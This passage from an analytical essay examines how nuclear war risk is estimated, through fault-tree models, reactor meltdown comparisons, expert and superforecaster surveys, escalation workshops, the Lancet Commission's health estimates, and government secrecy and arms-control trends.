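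The hardest input to estimate is the chance that a leader who receives a convincing false alarm will launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of no leader who had faced one during a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. For calm periods, they had one case. In 1995, Russian warning officers thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and Boris Yeltsin had to consider whether to respond but did not launch. Updating the same starting assumption with that case lowers the average to one in three.

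A much simpler calculation shows how much this input matters. Barrett and colleagues date the present warning procedures to about 1975. In the 51 years since, the Norwegian rocket alarm is the only one publicly known to have reached that stage, a rate of about 2% a year.

| Chance that the leader launches | Annual risk of war by false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% |
| 1 in 3 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.2% |
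| 1 in 100 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002% |

The historical record gives little basis for choosing between these rows. A leader with a one-in-three chance of launching would still have held back in 1995 two times out of three. The result therefore depends mostly on the prior, which favors the top of the table. The prior treats all probabilities as equally likely, so it gives only a 1% chance that the true figure is below 1 in 100. Many people who have studied how leaders behave would assign that range a much higher probability.

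The same kind of prior had an odd effect elsewhere in the model. Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance that a serious alarm would reach the president partly from the number of past alarms that had not. When they assumed fewer false alarms, they had fewer such cases to count, so the estimated chance rose. This offset part of the benefit of having fewer alarms.

### Missing routes and shared causes

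A fault tree includes only the failures its designers thought of. The second part of the National Academies study says a reliable analysis needs an "in principle complete" description of how the present could lead to the outcome. The first part says it is possible, perhaps even likely, that a nuclear war will start for reasons current analyses overlook. Lundgren's model leaves out a deranged leader, a surprise attack in peacetime and an unauthorized launch. Each omission can only lower the total, because no route has a negative probability.

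Analysts can also go wrong by treating failures as independent. In a crisis, for example, several safeguards may fail together. Suppose a power plant needs backup power once a year, and each of its two generators fails one time in 100. Both would fail together by chance about once in 10,000 years. But if a flood that disables both comes once in 1,000 years, the plant would lose all backup power about 11 times in 10,000 years.

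The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 involved both errors. The National Academies found that Japanese operators' risk assessments before the disaster covered only events inside the plant, such as equipment failures, and that nearly all of them considered one reactor at a time. An earthquake and tsunami then cut the power to several reactors at once, and three of them melted down.

Models of nuclear war have similar weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues assumed that false alarms arrive at random, and that a terrorist nuclear attack would coincide with a US-Russian crisis only by chance. They acknowledge that terrorists might choose such a moment, or cause the crisis themselves. Dependence can also lower the total, because if two routes to war tend to arise in the same crises, adding their probabilities counts some wars twice.

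### Reactor meltdowns as a test

The method can be tested on nuclear reactors because some have melted down. The Reactor Safety Study examined two American designs and estimated about one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Reviewers later found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had at least identified the kind of accident that occurred, a small coolant leak made worse by human error.

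After Fukushima, Ramana concluded in *Beyond our imagination* (2011) that severe accidents had been much more frequent than risk models predicted. The size of the gap depends on what one counts. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, about 3,600 of them in the United States.

| What is counted | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Actual | Chance of at least that many |
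|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 0.7 | 3 | 4% |
| Reactors worldwide | 0.7 | 5 | 0.1% |
| American reactors | 0.2 | 1 | 17% |

The three accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Counting smaller partial meltdowns, mostly at early reactors, would raise the total. The last column assumes that meltdowns are independent, but a single tsunami caused three of the five, so the 0.1% exaggerates the evidence against the study. Chernobyl's design was also very different from the two in the study. The prediction was too low by a factor of about four to seven, which is respectable for a first attempt, but engineers had far better data on pumps and valves than anyone has on how leaders behave in a nuclear crisis.

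Lower predicted failure rates are much harder to check. Hellman compares the danger from nuclear deterrence to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear plants, using a figure of one catastrophic failure per million reactor-years for a modern plant. By the rule of three, confirming that figure would take three million reactor-years without such a failure. Nuclear plants have had two large releases of radioactivity, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years. At that rate, the same danger would equal living among between one and 36 plants, although both sites had older designs.

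Regulators also learn from precursors, incidents in which some of the steps toward a meltdown occur. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading readings led operators to cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and someone stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. Much the same sequence destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island 18 months later.

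Analysts measure how close an incident came to a meltdown by setting the probability of each failure that happened to 1 in the model and keeping the normal failure rates for everything else. Suppose one of two pumps has failed, the other fails one time in 100, and operators would then fail to restore cooling one time in ten. Then the incident had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a meltdown. Analysts estimate the meltdown rate by adding up these chances for all incidents and dividing by the total reactor-years of operation.

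The first large American precursor study, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979 and estimated one meltdown in every 220 to 590 reactor-years. Even at the lower rate, American reactors would have had about six meltdowns by 2011, but they had one. Safety improvements after Three Mile Island may explain part of the difference. The study's rate was therefore too high, at least for later decades, while the rate from the original fault trees was probably too low. Precursor analysis is harder still for nuclear war, because engineers can start a backup pump thousands of times to see how often it fails, but there is no equivalent test for a president's decisions.

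### When the model itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a very small calculated risk may be much less reassuring than it looks, because the calculation might be wrong. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe given a sound model) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe given a flawed model) × P(flawed)

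Suppose a safety study finds that a missile-warning system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a nuclear war each year. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the study contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000:

(1 in 1 billion × 0.999) + (1 in 10,000 × 0.001) ≈ 1 in 10 million

The total is about 100 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Checking the study for mistakes would therefore help much more than refining its answer to one in a trillion, which would make almost no difference to the total.

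Even excellent scientists make serious mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion.

The argument has much less effect on the published estimates for nuclear war, because they are already high. If there is a 50% chance that Barrett and colleagues' model is badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is 0.1% a year, the combined estimate falls from 0.9% to 0.5% a year. The argument matters most when a model multiplies many steps to reach a very small probability. Six steps with a one-in-ten chance each give one in a million, but a single overlooked connection between them could make the true risk many times higher.

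### Comparing ways to reduce the risk

Models of this kind are more useful for comparing safety measures. Barrett and colleagues tested two. The first is to keep submarines farther from an enemy's coast, which would give leaders more time to check a warning. Missiles launched from nearby can arrive so quickly that leaders have almost none. The second is to take missiles off high alert half the time, without letting the other side know when.

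| Measure | If one country adopts it | If both do |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Keep submarines far away | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Lower the alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The unknown chance of a launch matters much less here. If leaders were a tenth as likely to launch in every situation, all the figures would fall about tenfold, but moving both countries' submarines would still remove about two-thirds of the risk.

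The absolute level of risk matters again when a measure reduces one danger and increases another. Barrett and colleagues warn that a country might exploit an agreement on submarines to launch a surprise attack. Suppose a measure halves the risk of war by false alarm but doubles the risk of deliberate attack from 0.05% to 0.1% a year. If the false-alarm risk starts at 0.9%, the total annual risk falls from 0.95% to 0.55%. If it starts at 0.02%, the bottom of the model's 90% range, the total rises from 0.07% to 0.11%.

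A model can also help officials decide what to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues found that uncertainty about nuclear terrorism had little effect on their results, while uncertainty about decision times and the chance of a launch had a large effect. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) describe reactor models as an important tool for supporting decisions at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, even after Fukushima. For nuclear weapons, the National Academies suggest that narrower questions may be more useful to decision makers than the overall risk. For example, engineers can test whether the communications that control nuclear forces work as intended.

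## Expert forecasts and published risk assessments

Analysts who model nuclear war have to guess the last few inputs. Survey researchers instead ask people to estimate the risk directly. No respondent in any of these surveys has seen a war between nuclear powers, so the answers are judgments, although reporting them with sample sizes and medians can make them look like measurements. Official risk assessments can give a similar impression when they put nuclear war or AI on the same scale as obesity or pandemics, which have long records.

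### The largest survey of nuclear specialists

In spring 2024, Williams and colleagues asked 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The median participant spent nine hours on this survey and a second one about policies. The researchers also asked 401 members of the public the same question.

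| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Median as an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% |

The last column spreads each median evenly over about 21 years.

The answers varied widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the experts gave at least 18.5%, so the experts' mean must have been above 6%, even if the rest gave the lowest answers consistent with the table. Calculating expected deaths requires the mean, because the median would still be 5% if the whole top quarter had answered 99%.

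The sample was also partly self-selected. The researchers emailed 514 specialists, 239 people registered, 171 had enough experience and 110 finished the first survey. People who worry about nuclear war may be more willing to spend a working day on a survey about it, and more likely to have chosen the field. The answers about Korea are slight evidence of this. Experts who chose to answer questions about the Korean Peninsula gave it a 28% chance of being the main cause of any catastrophe, while the other experts gave it 20%. The differences for the other regions tested were small enough to be chance.

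The fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters matters for policy. Both groups considered a secure network that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk in a crisis. The median expert thought it would cut the risk by 25%, and that $500 million of funding would raise the chance of its creation from 15% to 25%. On those figures, the money would lower the chance of a catastrophe by an eighth of a percentage point:

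5% × 25% × (25% − 15%) = 0.125%

If the catastrophe killed 10 million people, that would save 12,500 lives on average, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' medians give 1,200 lives, at about $417,000 each. The groups agreed much more closely on the percentage by which policies would reduce the risk. The median expert thought that six policies together would cut it by 50%, and the median superforecaster thought 42%.

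The experts' answers do not fit together well. The median expert gave a 1% chance that someone would deliberately detonate a nuclear weapon outside a test before 2030, and a 1.3% chance of an inadvertent detonation, in which a state wrongly believes it is retaliating. A deliberate detonation would multiply the median expert's forecast of catastrophe by four, and an inadvertent one by three. For someone who starts at 5%, that means 20% and 15%. Detonations before 2030 would then contribute less than half a percentage point to the total:

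(1% × 20%) + (1.3% × 15%) ≈ 0.4%

The other 4.6 points would have to come from the 15 years after 2030, so the annual risk would have to more than quadruple, from 0.07% to 0.31%. Perhaps nobody held exactly these views, since each median may come from a different person. But individual participants contradicted themselves too, and the researchers had to drop at least one forecast from 50 of the 151 because it conflicted with the person's other answers or written reasons. The dropped forecasts made up less than 5% of all those analyzed.

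### Earlier surveys and their thresholds

Williams and colleagues also collected results from earlier surveys, which asked about different events.

| Survey | Event | Median | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 50 experts, 2015 | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War by 2030 | 6.8% | 0.45% |
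| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | Same | 1% | 0.05% |

The 2015 figure is doubtful because Williams and colleagues give it as 6.8% by 2030 in their table but as 5% over 25 years, or only 0.2% a year, in their text.

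The 2022 and 2024 surveys are the most useful pair to compare, because both separated experts from superforecasters. If both expert medians were right, almost half of the nuclear wars that kill 10 million people would go on to kill 800 million. The superforecasters' medians are stranger. They are about 0.05% a year for both events, which could be right only if practically every nuclear catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. The two surveys may have had different respondents, so this doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. But it suggests that the size of an event may have little effect on people's answers when they have to choose a very small probability.

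In the 2022 forecasts, the experts gave a 1% chance by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. All three convert to 0.11% or 0.12% a year, so these forecasts also give no information about whether the present is unusually dangerous.

Only the 2005 survey's forecast period has ended. There was no nuclear attack in the ten years it covered, but the median expert had given an 80% chance of there being none, so the result is hardly evidence against the forecast. In the 1997 survey, 23 people without specialist training gave a median of 30%, one percentage point above the experts.

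### Escalation one step at a time

The surveys covered the whole world over decades. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment asked narrower questions at three one-day workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country specialists and skilled forecasters. Each group considered four hypothetical crises, set in 2029, that had already killed 25 people. In one of them, North Korean missiles hit a South Korean air base where the United States was building a store for nuclear warheads.

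Participants estimated the chance that each crisis would climb from one level to the next:

- Level 0: the initial crisis
- Level 1: 100 more deaths
- Level 2: the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
- Level 3: the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region
- Level 4: the United States uses one
- Level 5: the adversary uses one against a US state

They could also add a chance of skipping levels, such as going straight from an alert to an attack on a US state.

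The resulting estimates of the chance of nuclear war differed by many orders of magnitude, and for one of the Chinese crises, the estimated chances of reaching level 5 differed by twenty. If that crisis started again every second, an attack on a US state would come after 11 seconds on average by one participant's figures, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Part of the spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000 for all five, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step therefore becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the outcome. The lowest figure, about one in a billion trillion, can't be taken literally, because the participant was far more likely than that to have made a mistake.

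Carnegie attributes the spread in estimates mainly to real disagreement about how wars escalate, but the method probably added to it. Some participants did not understand conditional probability when they arrived, and a few still struggled after practicing. The workshops also set no time limit on a crisis. The forecasters generally expected events to unfold more slowly than the nuclear specialists did, and said a one-year limit would have lowered their estimates.

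Inexperience and the open time limit can't fully explain the disagreement among forecasts, because the March 2022 forecasts for London had neither problem and still differed by a factor of four million. With a spread that wide, the combined estimate depends heavily on the method of averaging. The ordinary average of the highest and lowest London estimates is 0.01%, while the geometric average is 0.00001%, a thousand times lower.

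Participants in the workshops disagreed about the route to war as well as its likelihood. There were 16 possible routes from the initial crisis to an attack on a US state. On average, a participant's figures gave a 70% to 75% chance that such an attack would come by the route that person considered most likely. Yet in each crisis, participants as a group picked five to eight different routes as the most likely. In one North Korean crisis, one participant was practically certain that an attack would come without any intermediate step, and another was certain that it would come after all of them. Most participants had stressed in discussion how hard it was to foresee the course of a crisis, so their figures implied much more confidence than they had expressed there.

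Participants were fairly optimistic about what would follow the first nuclear explosion. In about two-thirds of cases, a participant's figures implied that a nuclear war was most likely to end at level 3 and least likely to reach level 5. But level 3 included a test or demonstration blast outside the adversary's territory, which participants generally thought was the most likely way for a crisis to turn nuclear, so their figures do not show that they expected a war to stop after a strike on a city.

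Carnegie found no relationship between participants' expertise and their estimates, whereas the experts in the 2024 survey gave a median estimate five times as high as the superforecasters'. These results are compatible, because Carnegie had only 36 participants, and their answers varied so widely that it could easily have missed a fivefold difference between two groups.

The workshops were more informative about where to look for ways to reduce the risk. Participants' figures implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40% to 45% chance it would do so before 100 more people had died. Carnegie therefore suggests paying more attention to preventing alerts early in a crisis. States have alerted their nuclear forces in several crises, so researchers can at least check this part of the forecast against history.

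### The estimate for Kherson

US intelligence reportedly made another conditional estimate in fall 2022, of a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled its troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew from the city that November without being encircled, so nobody can say whether the estimate was accurate.

The overall chance of nuclear use depended on how likely the encirclement was. If that chance was one in five, this route contributed 10%. If it was one in three and there was no other route, the total would roughly match the 16% that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave for the following year. The intelligence agencies and the forecasters may therefore have agreed, although someone who heard only "50%" would think the agencies were three times as worried.

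Forecasts like this one can also change the outcome. President Biden reportedly spoke of nuclear "Armageddon" after a briefing on the intelligence. If the American warnings to Moscow that followed helped deter Putin, the estimate could have been accurate when the agencies made it, even though Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Fear of escalation also made Washington reluctant to supply Ukraine with long-range weapons. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said in early 2025 that even a rise in the risk from 5% to 15% would be extremely serious.

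### Whether forecasting skill carries over

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers soon became known. In tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, the best of them consistently beat their competitors on subjects such as elections and disease outbreaks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for this skill covers forecasts one to six months ahead. Studies of longer-range forecasts have mostly used quantities with plenty of past data, such as economic output or defense spending.

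Forecasters can find and correct their mistakes when their questions are resolved often. Someone who gives a 10% chance to each of 200 events should see about 20 of them happen, and can adjust if 40 do. Nobody gets this practice with nuclear catastrophes. The median expert gave a 95% chance that none would happen by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 99%. If none happens, the result would favor the superforecaster's estimate by a ratio of only 1.04. It would take 73 such periods without a catastrophe, or more than 1,500 years, to favor that estimate by 20 to 1.

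The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 project that produced two rows of the table of surveys above, asked about many dangers besides nuclear war. It defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity. It recruited 89 superforecasters, 65 specialists in particular dangers and 15 in extinction risk generally, according to Hindustan Times' *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*

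| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts' estimates were about twice as high as superforecasters' for nuclear catastrophe and almost six times as high for AI catastrophe, but superforecasters gave higher estimates for natural pandemics. Both groups considered nuclear war and AI much more dangerous than anything else on the list.

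In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had organized the tournament, checked the short-range forecasts that had come due. Neither the superforecasters nor the experts had been clearly more accurate overall, and people who did well on these questions did not share a particular view of the long-range risks. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median superforecaster had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the median expert had given it 8.6%.

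That one result favors the experts by 3.7 to 1 and is a reason to distrust low estimates of AI risk that assume slow progress. It supports the experts' 12% much less strongly, because a forecaster who was badly wrong about when AI would win a mathematics medal could still be right about whether it will kill 800 million people.

More recent forecasts still differ. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports "wide divergence" over AI catastrophe among the forecasters who worked with the Lancet Commission on its October 2026 assessment.

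### The Lancet Commission's healthy life-years

The commission estimated how many years of healthy life the world could lose to each of 17 threats by 2100, counting both early deaths and years of illness or disability. Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) reports that the commission included a threat if it led to the loss of more than a billion healthy years in the reference scenario or could cause human extinction. Only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI met the extinction criterion. The commission estimated that nuclear conflict could cause 133 million deaths and the loss of 9.35 billion healthy years, and that malicious AI could cause the loss of 10.4 billion healthy years.

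For threats with long records, the commission used forecasts from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center that tracks death and disease worldwide. Researchers can project the effects of obesity from decades of measurements, but they have no similar record for AI. CNN notes that the AI estimate is theoretical because no malicious AI event on a global scale has happened. The estimates for obesity and malicious AI are about the same number of healthy years, so the totals alone don't show that the obesity estimate has far better evidence behind it.

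News reports also differ on what the totals mean. CNN describes the 10.4 billion years as the potential loss from malicious AI. Correio do Estado's *Especialistas identificam 17 ameaças catastróficas à saúde humana* describes the same figure, and both nuclear figures, as the harm that preventive measures could avert. The two amounts would be equal only if prevention removed the danger completely.

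Deriving a probability from these totals requires further assumptions. According to Infobae, the commission did not compare the threats' probabilities, and each estimate combines several plausible scenarios. For example, if the 133 million deaths are an average over possible futures, most of them without a nuclear war, then dividing that figure by the number of people such a war would kill gives the chance of one by 2100.

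| Deaths in the war | Implied chance by 2100 | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 27% | 0.42% |
| 1 billion | 13% | 0.19% |
| 5 billion | 2.7% | 0.04% |

The same total is therefore consistent with annual risks that differ tenfold, a range that covers most of the gap between the estimates of the superforecasters and the more worried experts in the 2024 survey.

Christopher Murray, the commission's co-chair, told Stanford Medicine that it probably does not matter whether the risk of extinction from AI is 1%, 5% or 10%, because the world should take any of them seriously. This is sensible as a reason to act, but the choice of probability would greatly affect an estimate in healthy life-years. If eight billion people each lost 40 healthy years to extinction, the total loss would be 320 billion years. The expected loss would be 3.2 billion years at a 1% risk, about a third of the figure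 for obesity, and 32 billion at 10%, about three times the obesity figure.

The commissioners also had to choose which threats to consider. According to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, they left out meteors and thought it was too early to include mirror life, a proposed kind of organism built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognize. AI was on the list from the start, which Murray says caused "a lot of giggling" three years earlier. He told Stanford Medicine that it was included partly because people such as the philosopher Toby Ord had already written about the danger. The commission is therefore not fully independent confirmation of Ord's concerns.

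Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that an editorial published with the commission's findings calls the likelihood of both extinction threats "low." "Low" could describe either the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 or the experts' 3%.

### Risk registers

The UK government's National Risk Register places each danger on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. It puts the chance of a severe pandemic at between 5% and 25% over five years, or 1.0% to 5.6% a year. The historical record reasonably supports this range. There have been six pandemics since 1918, counting the one in 1977 that probably escaped from a laboratory, and at that rate the chance of a new one within five years is about 25%. Counting only the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, which each killed more than 10 million people, the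 chance is about 9%.

Officials estimate the chance of a deliberate attack over two years from what they know of the attacker's intentions and abilities and the target's weaknesses. These are judgments about people, often based on secret intelligence, and if such an attack has never happened, there are no past cases to check them against. But the grid uses the same five levels for both kinds of danger, so a pandemic and an attack can share a level even if one rating is based on a century of outbreaks and the other on an official's opinion.

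The grid also doesn't separate the largest dangers from one another. Its lowest likelihood level covers everything below 0.2%, and its highest impact level starts at about 1,000 deaths. An attack with a 0.1% chance of killing 2,000 people would therefore occupy the same square as one with a 0.1% chance, or even a one-in-a-billion chance, of killing 20 million. The grid may be adequate for deciding which emergencies local services should prepare for, but it doesn't help estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

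In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered six hazards: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They estimated likelihoods only where they considered it feasible. Astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date eruptions, so estimates for those hazards can come from physical records. An estimate for nuclear war or AI would have to come from judgments like those that differed by twenty orders of magnitude in Carnegie's workshops. Omitting an estimate avoids false precision, but readers may then assume that the hazard without one is smaller.

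## Secrecy, change and the present day

Today's risk is especially hard to estimate for two reasons. Governments hide many of the most relevant incidents, often for decades. The world also changes, so older evidence may reflect a risk that has since grown or shrunk.

### Incidents that come to light decades later

Someone who studied the Cuban missile crisis in 1990 could have read every published source without learning about the Soviet battlefield weapons in Cuba or the nuclear torpedo on the submarine B-59. The battlefield weapons became public 30 years after the crisis, and the torpedo 40 years after.

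The facts about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983, emerged just as slowly. NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and according to US intelligence documents, Soviet air units in East Germany responded by loading nuclear bombs onto some aircraft. A secret review for the White House in 1990 concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger." The government released the review in 2015, 32 years after the exercise, and the details about the aircraft in 2021. Even with these documents, it remains disputed how dangerous the exercise was. The historian Simon Miles argues that it never brought the two sides close to war.

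Long delays in disclosure can make the recent past look safer than it was. Suppose four serious incidents happen every decade, and each one that is still secret has a 3% chance of becoming public each year. On average, the public in 2026 would know about 2.9 of the four incidents from the 1980s but only 0.6 of the four from the past decade. The known record would show a fivefold improvement even though the rate of incidents had stayed the same.

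Some incidents are impossible to hide. A stray Indian missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, and India admitted the launch within two days. Governments can more easily conceal what happens inside a submarine, a warning center or a secret laboratory. Moscow concealed the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, a laboratory leak, for 13 years.

### What nuclear states publish

Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces* that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals. Researchers used to get official figures on American and Russian long-range weapons from declarations under New START, the last treaty that limited those weapons, but it expired in February 2026 and has not been replaced. The treaty also let each country inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year, but the pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and the war in Ukraine disrupted them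 further (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026).

Britain stopped publishing the size of its arsenal in 2021, when it also raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 warheads. President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would stop too, and would build more weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. China has long treated secrecy as part of its deterrent. According to Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, China's fairly small arsenal has to survive an attack because China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and publishing details would help an enemy target it. If that is right, secrecy may reduce the risk as well as making it harder to estimate.

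Even well-informed estimates differ. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 usable warheads. Kristensen and Korda think the figure is closer to 4,400. The difference is about a third the size of China's arsenal. Warhead totals are among the less useful facts for estimating the chance of war. Records of false alarms and how commanders responded would help more, but governments rarely release those records.

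### Would classified data settle the matter?

Even officials with access to secret files may not know how great the risk is. The best public evidence on this is the second part of the National Academies study, whose committee held classified meetings over seven months to learn how US agencies assess nuclear risk. The committee found many efforts to answer narrow questions, such as how to secure nuclear materials, but few that addressed the overall risk.

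The main exception for nuclear war is Strategic Command's assessment of the risk that deterrence will fail, which covers each nuclear-armed adversary separately. Analysts refresh it daily, and the commander summarizes it in a weekly update to the secretary of defense. The president received a briefing on it at least twice early in the war in Ukraine. But the assessment is qualitative and leaves out minor conflicts, cyber operations, AI and accidental or inadvertent launches. It therefore excludes the entire route to war that Barrett and colleagues modeled with their fault tree.

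Other gaps are just as important. US intelligence agencies, for reasons of oversight, do not analyze how adversaries interact with American plans and choices, although the danger in a crisis depends largely on how each side reacts to the other. The Pentagon's models of nuclear explosions concentrate on immediate military effects, such as blast, and leave out most of the longer-term harm, so they can't be used to identify which nuclear wars would kill 10 million people.

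The committee did not claim to have found every assessment or judge the quality of those it found, so a better secret estimate may exist. But it reported that officials elsewhere in the government either did not know about Strategic Command's assessment or dismissed it, which makes it less likely that a reliable figure is shared across the government.

The secret files would still be valuable. For example, a complete list of American false alarms since 1984 could show whether serious ones are becoming more common. But no government has all the evidence. The US government could not have learned about B-59's torpedo from its own files in 1962, and full access to one country's records today would leave out those of the other eight nuclear states.

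Secret estimates can also become distorted when they reach the public. In Bob Woodward's account, the 50% estimate from 2022 depended on the encirclement of Russian troops in Kherson, but Bunn says the condition was a Ukrainian threat to Crimea. The two events have different likelihoods, and outsiders can't check which one the agencies meant.

### How recent is "now"?

Full disclosure would not solve the problem of change. The 3.6% upper bound on the annual risk of a nuclear catastrophe comes from treating all 81 years since 1945 as equally relevant. Someone who thinks only recent years resemble the present has to discard the rest, which quickly raises the bound.

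| Start of the record | Time without a nuclear catastrophe | 95% upper bound on annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| First use of nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 years | 3.6% |
| Collapse of the Soviet Union, 1991 | 35 years | 8.2% |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea, 2014 | 12 years | 22% |
| Discovery of China's new missile silo fields, 2021 | 5 years | 45% |
| Expiry of New START, February 2026 | 10 months | 97% |

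The last row shows that ten months is far too short a time to rule out even an enormous risk, not that the expiry of New START made nuclear war almost certain.

One compromise is to keep the old years but count them for less. If each year counts 5% less than the year after it, the 81 years count as about 20 recent ones, and the bound is 14%. A discount of 1% gives a bound of 5%, and a discount of 10% gives 26%. The data can't show which discount is right, because they contain no catastrophes whose frequency could have changed. By contrast, researchers looking for a break in the record of conventional war can compare wars before and after 1950.

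Another approach is to use the whole record and then estimate how much today's risk differs from the average. If the average risk since 1945 was at most 3.6% a year, and today's risk is at most three times the average, then today's risk is at most 11% a year. The factor of three has to come from other evidence about what has changed.

Older evidence can remain useful even when technology changes quickly. AI models change within months, but Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that nuclear risk depends on how fast armed forces can absorb them, which takes much longer. If so, evidence from a few years ago may still describe how nuclear forces work today. This argument applies less to the companies that develop AI, since they can run a new model internally as soon as they have trained it.

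### Warheads and treaties

Whether the world's nuclear arsenal is growing depends on which warheads one counts. Kristensen and Korda estimate that there were 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026, far below the peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745, and the number deployed on missiles and aircraft rose by about 100, to 4,012. Part of the increase in deployed warheads comes from a new assessment of Russian forces and may not reflect any new deployment.

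More warheads would probably make a war deadlier and create more opportunities for accidents, but their effect on the chance of war is disputed. A country that expects its weapons to survive a first strike has less reason to launch in a hurry, so a larger Chinese arsenal could make a crisis with the United States safer. But it could also lead the United States, and then Russia, to build more warheads.

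How countries keep their weapons may matter more than how many they have. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which makes a rushed launch very difficult. Kristensen and Korda think it may now have up to 34 warheads with operational forces, and it is developing an early-warning system. They think the purpose is to strengthen its ability to retaliate. But a country with a warning system and missiles ready to fire can also respond to a false alarm, so a third major power may soon be able to start a war this way.

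The treaty record looks worse than the warhead totals. New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Portal Obronny reports that Putin offered to keep observing the old limits while negotiators worked on new ones, and Trump refused.

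Supporters of such treaties argue that limits and inspections keep each side from planning for the worst. Perry World House thinks nuclear risks have grown considerably while the means of managing them have weakened. But the expiry may have changed less than it seems, since inspections had stopped years earlier. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still carry out other risk-reduction measures from the Cold War. They have agreed to notify each other before certain missile launches, and their round-the-clock communication centers helped reassure Moscow about American intentions on September 11, 2001. China has far fewer such agreements with Russia and almost none with the United States.

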